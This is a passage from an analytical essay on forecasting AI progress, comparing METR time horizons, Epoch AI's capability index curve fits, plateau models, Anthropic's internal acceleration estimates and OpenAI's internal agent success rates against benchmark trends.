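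The results of repeated attempts at the same task are harder to explain by independent slips, because a model that failed through random slips would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. According to research that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites, every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

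If the risk per minute were constant throughout a task, succeeding four times in a row should be as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, even if some tasks were riskier per minute than others. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one, but another analysis cited there found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Either the risk rises during a task, contrary to Hamilton's finding, or a model can't do some tasks for reasons not reflected in how long they take humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* concludes that distinguishing these explanations would require experiments with the same task at several lengths. The chain of steps therefore doesn't describe well how models fail, though it does illustrate how small gains can matter.

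### Are hours just another arbitrary unit?

The best reply to Lewis is that hours of work mean something outside the test, because employers pay for them and customers wait for them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts time horizons among the few measures with natural units. Sinha and colleagues note that people are often paid for their time, so the length of tasks a model can complete may reflect its economic value better than its accuracy on short tasks does. Lewis accepts that doing tasks twice as long is "not a crazy bid" for being twice as productive.

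An hour of task length is a real unit, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of money or labour saved. A firm that can split its work into one-hour jobs can run many copies of a model with a one-hour horizon, so a longer horizon is worth most for jobs that can't be split up. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate, because a model that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

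Second, Lewis's formula only converts progress in difficulty into progress in hours, and progress in difficulty didn't have to be steady. If gains on METR's suite had shrunk from 6 points a year to 3, then 1.5, and so on, they would never have added up to more than 12 points. By Lewis's formula, the time horizon would then have levelled off at four times its starting value. Instead, it grew from a few seconds to many hours.

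Lewis could answer that steady progress is only linear if we measure it in difficulty. That is correct, and it is why both sides can accept the same data. They disagree about whether "capability" should mean the time horizon in hours or its logarithm, and more measurements of time horizons can't settle that.

### What is convention and what is finding?

The table separates the claims that depend on a choice of scale from those that the models could have proved wrong.

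| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability is growing exponentially | Convention | The answer changes if we use the logarithm of hours |
| The ECI rises in a straight line | Partly both | The spacing depends on the formula, but progress could have stalled on any reasonable version |
| A 6-point gain doubles the time horizon | Mostly convention | It depends on how many tasks of each length METR included |
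| Longer tasks are harder for AI | Finding | It holds for METR's software tasks but hardly at all for questions about videos |
| Time horizons on METR's suite double at a fairly steady rate | Finding | Models could have stalled or improved erratically |

Fields differ in speed whether horizons are plotted in hours or in their logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubles every 4 months still rises five times as steeply as one that doubles every 20 months, because it doubles three times a year rather than 0.6 times.

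But if Lewis is right about human time, equal doubling times don't necessarily mean equal progress in ability either. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time people need in one field and quadruples it in another. If models climbed one step every six months in both fields, their time horizon would double every six months in the first and every three months in the second. A shared doubling time would show that the fields progress at the same rate in hours of human work, which is useful for forecasting. To conclude that the underlying ability also progresses at the same rate, we would need to know how quickly human time grows with difficulty in each field.

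## Which curve best predicts later results?

Even when analysts agree on a scale, several curves usually fit the past results. A flexible curve tends to fit them more closely than a simple one, but it doesn't necessarily predict the next result better. In the invented example below, an analyst fits a straight line and a cubic curve to the results from periods 0 to 3 only. A cubic has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any four points.

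| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Straight line | 10.3 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Cubic | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 32 | 60 |

The cubic matches the first four results perfectly but misses the next two by 10 and 36. The line misses them by 0.5 and 0.3. An out-of-sample test compares curves by how far they miss results that the analyst didn't use to fit them. The usual summary is the square root of the average squared miss, which is 0.4 for the line and 26 for the cubic.

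### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026 to find out whether AI progress had sped up. It used the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. It took the logarithm of the time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth in hours. It then compared eight curves:

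| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own steady rate |
| Line with at most one bend | It changes once, if at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
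| Exponential | It grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | It becomes infinite on a particular date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later results. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each cut-off, because six months is long enough to count as a forecast and still leaves several forecasts to compare.

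Epoch AI also tried four ways of choosing the data points, in case the choice affected the outcome. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third took the best score available on each day. The fourth did the same but drew straight lines between records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

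The two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted later results best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For example, if the time horizon of other models doubled every eight months, that of reasoning models would double every 2.7 to 4 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 for other models and 8 to 23 for reasoning models.

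These results count against a single steady exponential, even within one measure. Several of the curves that speed up continuously did almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It tested the ranking by leaving out one data point or one stretch of data at a time and checking whether another curve then ranked first. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

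The test is also less strict than it sounds. Epoch AI tested the two lines on later results, but it already knew about reasoning models when it included those lines among the candidates. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, that September. None of Epoch AI's eight curves is designed to level off, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

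On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted later results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on these conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change of speed.

The results are mixed evidence for a common trend. Three measures sped up at about the same time, as we would expect if one change in how developers build models raised them all. But the three are not independent, since they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well. If reasoning models improved faster mainly because of that training, progress in other fields may have continued at its old rate, and the gap between fields would have widened since 2024.

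### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues reached a very different forecast from METR's data on 15 record-setting models, the latest released in November 2025. Their simplest curve is a single logistic curve for the time horizon in minutes, which puts the point of fastest growth at 6 June 2025. They also propose a model with two components:

time horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

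Two further constants set the size of each component, and the second component applies only to reasoning models. The idea is that base ability grew quickly as developers used more data and larger models, and that reasoning drove further progress as this growth slowed. Because the components multiply, rapid progress in one can keep the total growing when the other has levelled off.

Ge and colleagues modelled how the components change over time with S-curves, exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves joined from several pieces. The table gives each curve's error on the data used to fit it. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, assuming the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data.

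| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves had an advantage in this comparison. METR's exponential has two adjustable numbers, the single S-curve three and the pair of S-curves six, for only 15 data points. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they fitted the curves differently. The fit for the single S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, which is what the table measures, while the fit for METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm.

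That difference matters a lot when horizons range from seconds to hours. An error of 5 minutes is tiny for GPT-5, whose horizon was more than two hours, but larger than GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes. Ranking curves by squared error in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on how well they match the newest models.

The last row shows that the errors depend partly on how the curves were fitted. With reasoning ability set to zero, the two-component exponential becomes METR's exponential, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' success on individual tasks instead of to their horizons. The large error therefore doesn't prove that growth isn't exponential.

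Ge and colleagues base their forecast on two S-curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning ability. By their estimate, base ability grew fastest on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would grow fastest on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off unless there is a new breakthrough. They present this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast rather than a refutation of it, and say that later data should decide between the two.

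### How the forecasts have done so far

Some of those data now exist. The next table extends two exponentials from GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025 on METR's enlarged suite. One doubles every seven months, the rate for the whole period since 2019, and the other doubles about every four months, the rate since 2024. METR had published both doubling times before GPT-5 came out.

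| Model | Months after GPT-5 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 12 hours (interval 5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 6.6 hours | 12 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 11 hours | 29 hours | About a work week |

The faster exponential was closest all three times, and if anything, its forecasts were too low. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes both forecasts, the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours when METR tested Mythos Preview, and the figure for Astra comes from press reports about a newer suite.

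The single S-curve has predicted later results worst. It puts the fastest growth in June 2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes. A logistic curve is at half its maximum when it grows fastest, so the maximum would be a little over three hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the paper, and even the lower end of the interval for its horizon is 5 hours. METR's enlarged suite gave GPT-5 a horizon about a third longer than the old suite did, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. By 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) had reported that the new estimate showed the trend speeding up. Ge and colleagues used the single curve to locate the point of fastest growth and did not offer it as an accurate forecast.

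The forecast from the pair of S-curves is harder to reject, because it differs from METR's only after July 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, again starting from GPT-5, it will be about 9 hours in that month. Even if it then doubled once more before levelling off, it would stay well below a 40-hour week. The report on Astra therefore counts against the plateau. So does the 20 November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues conclude that public models are still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research.

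The explanation behind the forecast could still be right. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops growing. In the next table, the time horizon starts at 1 minute. Technologies arrive one period apart, and each multiplies the horizon by up to 10 along an S-curve.

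| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two technologies (minutes) | 2 | 19 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Three technologies (minutes) | 2 | 19 | 185 | 891 | 998 |

The two series are the same until period 1, so early results can't show whether a third technology will follow. If growth continues, a defender of the theory can say that another breakthrough has arrived. The theory can therefore be fitted to any outcome after the fact, but it only helps a forecaster who knows when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

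### Did the tests cause the 2024 acceleration?

Two lines could predict later scores best even if models did not begin to improve faster in 2024. Test makers released many new benchmarks around that time, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. Adding these tests to the ECI may have weighted it towards the newest models' strengths.

The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply. In the ECI's data, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme values together. If the ECI's assumption about the shape of the benchmarks' curves is wrong, steady progress can appear to speed up once models reach the sharper tests.

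METR's time horizons could contain a similar distortion. The suite combines very short tasks (SWAA) with longer ones (HCAST), and the best models moved from the first set to the second around when progress seemed to speed up. Long tasks should separate models more sharply because they require many correct steps. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task with ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%.

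METR's formula fits one slope to each model for all its tasks, so the slope is a compromise between the two sets. As a result, passing more tasks can shorten a model's estimated horizon. If we change the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon gets about 25% shorter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. METR's original paper also found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone, as the sceptic would expect.

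WeirdML V2 is a partial control. It is a single test with fairly low discrimination, so its trend involves no switch to a more discriminating test partway through, and progress on it did not speed up. The mathematics index may fit the pattern too. Its oldest component, MATH Level 5, has 30–40% lower discrimination than the newer ones, and the index's acceleration looks smaller than the ECI's, though the sceptic judged that difference by eye. But Epoch AI's explanation for WeirdML, that developers hadn't trained for its conditions, also predicts a straight line, so the WeirdML result doesn't favour either explanation.

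The distortion seems too small to explain the acceleration in time horizons measured in hours, which is a problem for the sceptic. METR's doubling times of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023 amount to 3.7 and 5.6 doublings over two years, a difference of almost two doublings. Shortening a horizon by 25%, as in the Opus 4.6 example, changes it by only 0.4 doublings. That figure covers one model and one kind of error, so the total distortion could be larger. But it would have to be several times larger to explain the acceleration. The objection is stronger against claims about underlying ability, since a constant gain in ability could still lengthen the horizon faster on longer tasks.

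The blogger nostalgebraist raises a second difficulty in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. The entry divides the ECI record by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. They began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning, and then set most of the records. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but show a similar acceleration in late 2025.

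If sharper tests had stretched the scale, they should have stretched it for every company whose models had reached the same level, so it is hard to see why Anthropic's scores would have bent a year later than OpenAI's. Tests that favour reasoning models could explain part of the delay, because Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, but its scores didn't bend until months later. The data for single companies are sparse, so the timing is uncertain. A better test would be to run models from 2022 to 2026 on one set of tasks with similar discrimination throughout, including tasks that don't favour reasoning.

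### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The most recent evidence of acceleration concerns a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on internal data that Anthropic provided between 12 August and 29 October. METR saw scores for unreleased models and figures on training, and interviewed about 15 staff.

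METR measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it. After also considering other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

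Such a ratio depends on where the analyst places the bend. In April 2026, Anthropic published AECI results up to Claude Mythos Preview, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* sets out its estimates for two starting points:

| Bend placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

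The second ratio is so high because the score rose by about 8 points in only two months, between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That rise could be the start of faster progress or a single jump from an unusually strong model. Results since April suggest that the lower ratio was closer to the lasting rate, because METR's estimate of 1.9 covers six more months and several more models.

The choice between public and internal models matters less than some commentary implies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data include three unreleased systems, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The newsletter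 thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

The internal models make a single jump less plausible, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. Both 1.63 and 1.7 lie within METR's interval, so we can't tell from the graph how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from a faster trend.

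The AECI also has the same problems as the ECI. A ratio of two slopes is meaningful only if equal steps on the index represent equal amounts of progress. Anthropic's index mixes public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR warns that the AECI may overestimate the acceleration because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The AECI may also underestimate the acceleration, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

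With considerable uncertainty, METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. nostalgebraist's simpler explanation is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Each company sped up about twofold once, but the industry's record didn't speed up twice. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because a company can move compute from one kind of training to another without using more in total.

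The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and the best curve would bend upwards. If a new training method is the main cause, progress should continue along a steeper straight line until the method's gains run out, as Ge and colleagues expect to happen with reasoning.

Outsiders can't check which explanation METR's evidence supports, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster. If Anthropic releases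 Models 2 to 4, others could at least test whether the models' scores on public benchmarks also fall on the steeper line.

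## Does the trend hold on real work?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks designed as tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a 21 November 2026 essay by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, compares benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google on work that AI does for their own staff. Naam concludes that AI's time horizon on this work is dozens of times shorter than benchmarks suggest and that the gap is growing every month. There is good evidence that the gap is large, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the benchmarks and the companies count human time.

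### How large is the gap?

METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models reliably, so Naam estimates their horizons from their ECI scores. Like Ho and colleagues' formula, such a conversion relies on models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon. He then compares these estimates with internal horizons at an 80% success rate. Google's figure comes from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 13 October 2026.

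The ratios in the table are Naam's. Since 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, OpenAI's must be about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. The other lengths follow from those.

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Length | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ECI, for the same models | 6 to 7 hours | 33 | 41 |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario | 17 to 22 hours | 111 | 114 |
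| From the ECI, for the best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest, because the last row compares the best model in the industry with whatever models the two companies' staff were using. The 26.7 hours in that row also seems too long. On METR's usual curve, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three work weeks. Press reports on METR's newer suite give about one work week for GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same month. If that is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 8 hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The estimate from METR's tasks therefore gives about the same gap as the one from the ECI.

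The AI 2027 figures are shorter than the 26.7 hours, so by Naam's own estimates the scenario did not exaggerate progress on benchmarks. His case against it depends on whether a benchmark horizon also applies to research inside a company.

The agents are also more useful than an 80% horizon of 12 minutes suggests. They complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which may help a researcher a lot if the results are quick to check. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

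### How did OpenAI score its own work?

According to OpenAI's November report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% from March to October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The report builds on one from September, which describes OpenAI's method. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. The tasks were real work, but nobody timed a person doing them. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the real success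 rates are lower than reported.

The tasks are also the ones that researchers chose to hand over, which makes changes over time hard to interpret. Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
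| Writing code for the systems that run the models | 25% |

The second and fourth rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report. The overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers delegate more of the tasks that agents already do well. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and the code in the last row, and monitoring went from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 47%. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that such changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the gain.

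The mix of tasks can also shift in the other direction. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If they hand over harder work as soon as the agents can handle the easier work, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved. Without a fixed set of tasks, we can't tell which effect is larger.

### Is the gap widening?

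A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would not change the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every four months, as METR's have since 2024, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) similarly argues that even if all the measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead to agents that can do a large share of week-long software tasks within ten years. METR has also found a gap this large between fields that improve at a similar rate, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

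Naam argues that this gap is not constant, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. But four months is a very short period for this comparison, because METR's trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. Even if the internal horizon had not grown at all, the gap would only have doubled.

We can use OpenAI's percentages to roughly check the trend over seven months. We treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

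| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The table also supports his claim of slow growth at 80%, since the gap to a trend that doubles every four months would have grown 2.6-fold since March. At 50%, the gap would have grown only 1.3-fold, which is too little to distinguish from no change with data this rough.

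The 50% horizon deserves more trust than the 80% horizon, because October's success rates of 46% and 35% are close to 50% and far from 80%. To find the 80% horizon, we have to extend the curve to tasks an eighth as long as the estimated 50% horizon, so a small error in its slope has a large effect. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper. This would raise the 80% horizon to 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months, even though the agents had failed more often. Chance alone would typically move a rate of 35% by almost 7 points in a sample of 50 sessions, the smallest that OpenAI accepted in September, although a large company's real samples are probably much bigger.

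If we assume instead that the slope was the same in both months, the horizon doubles every three and a half months at any success rate. The same four percentages are therefore consistent with growth either slower or slightly faster than METR's trend. Data on tasks shorter than two hours would narrow the range, since the agents' success rates on those tasks should be closer to 80%. To show that the trends differ, OpenAI would also have to follow one fixed kind of work for a year or more.

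### Could the gap come from the measurements?

Naam ends the essay by replying to the objections that the ECI is not the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible.

Error in converting ECI scores to time horizons probably can't explain a factor of 33. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the time horizon doubles with every 5 points or so on the published index. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points, which is almost two years of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. But conversion error could explain a good part of the fourfold difference between the 6 to 7 hours for the companies' own models and the 26.7 hours for the best model.

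Anthropic's position also matters only for that difference. The ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with OpenAI's models at work, so Claude's ability doesn't affect it. But other companies may be better than OpenAI at turning benchmark ability into useful work. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on the company's progress irresponsible.

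Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or leave out a fact the agent can't find. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's usual curve, its 80% horizon would then be a fifth as long as if every task were possible, while its 50% horizon would be two-thirds as long. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes may remove some of these tasks, but an impossible request that clearly failed would still count as a failure.

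METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's hired professionals took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If it meant a researcher who already knows the project, its 12 minutes would be 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7. This difference and a modest share of impossible tasks could together explain the whole gap.

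Neither explanation justifies treating METR's hours as hours of work by a company's own staff, who know their projects and sometimes get unclear or impossible requests. But if the share of impossible tasks and the advantage of knowing the project stay the same, neither affects the doubling time.

### What do self-contained tasks leave out?

GDPval was meant to resemble real jobs more closely than a software test does, but Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that it shared a weakness with other benchmarks, because its tasks have to be clean and self-contained for OpenAI to run them on every new model. By then, models had matched the experts on GDPval, but the effect on the economy remained small. That small effect is weak evidence on its own, since firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works. Epoch AI's own trial is more direct evidence of what such a test misses.

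An Epoch AI researcher picked three tasks from the organisation's work, mostly his own, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it. The last column gives the date by which he thought an agent would have an even chance of producing a result he could use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | It worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
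| Write a newsletter article from survey data | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

He had given the agent about forty comments on the article over two rounds. These fixed some problems, such as missing graphs, but new ones appeared. The third task is dull work that takes a person about two hours, but one agent could not reliably copy and paste the text.

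One person's judgement of three tasks can't establish a trend, and he chose tasks he expected to be difficult. The models are also out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 did the writing, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The trial is more useful for showing what the work involved. A typical GDPval task ends when the model hands over a file. Here the agents also had to match a particular editor's taste, respond to criticism without breaking something else, and operate websites where a wrong click could have sent a garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

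Some of these obstacles have little to do with how long a task takes. In an earlier essay, Epoch AI gave the example of email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models could already write them well in 2025, but a model can't write the right reply without information such as whether the user wants the job the sender is offering, or what the two of them agreed last week. A model with a longer time horizon would still lack this information unless the user's company gave it access to calendars, messages and meeting notes, which would raise privacy problems. Progress on such work may therefore come in jumps when companies reorganise, even if the models improve steadily.

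Automating part of a job also changes the work left for people. If AI wrote better interview questions than Epoch AI's podcast hosts, the hosts would spend their effort on follow-up questions during the conversation. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. AI could then improve quickly at most of the tasks in a job while the people doing that job kept finding that AI failed at what they were working on.

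Judgement seems to be one of the remaining weaknesses of AI agents. OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents were still worse than people at choosing which ideas to pursue. This fits the poor results on judgement in METR's 20 November update.

### Can AI improve a real project more cheaply than people?

METR has also tried a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which needs no estimate of task length and no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

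METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the latest record, 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail, to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that work costs about $2,500, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

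Each agent started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

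At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, far more than the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison. The two figures measure different things, because an agent on the speedrun can fail many times and keep only what works, while OpenAI's success rates count every failure. The speedrun is real work, but it is the kind models do best, in which a stopwatch immediately shows whether a change has helped. Most office work lacks such immediate feedback.

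The newer models clearly did better than the older ones, but these results can't show whether the expenditure horizon is growing exponentially. The older models' horizons were effectively zero, so there is no meaningful starting value from which to calculate a doubling time.
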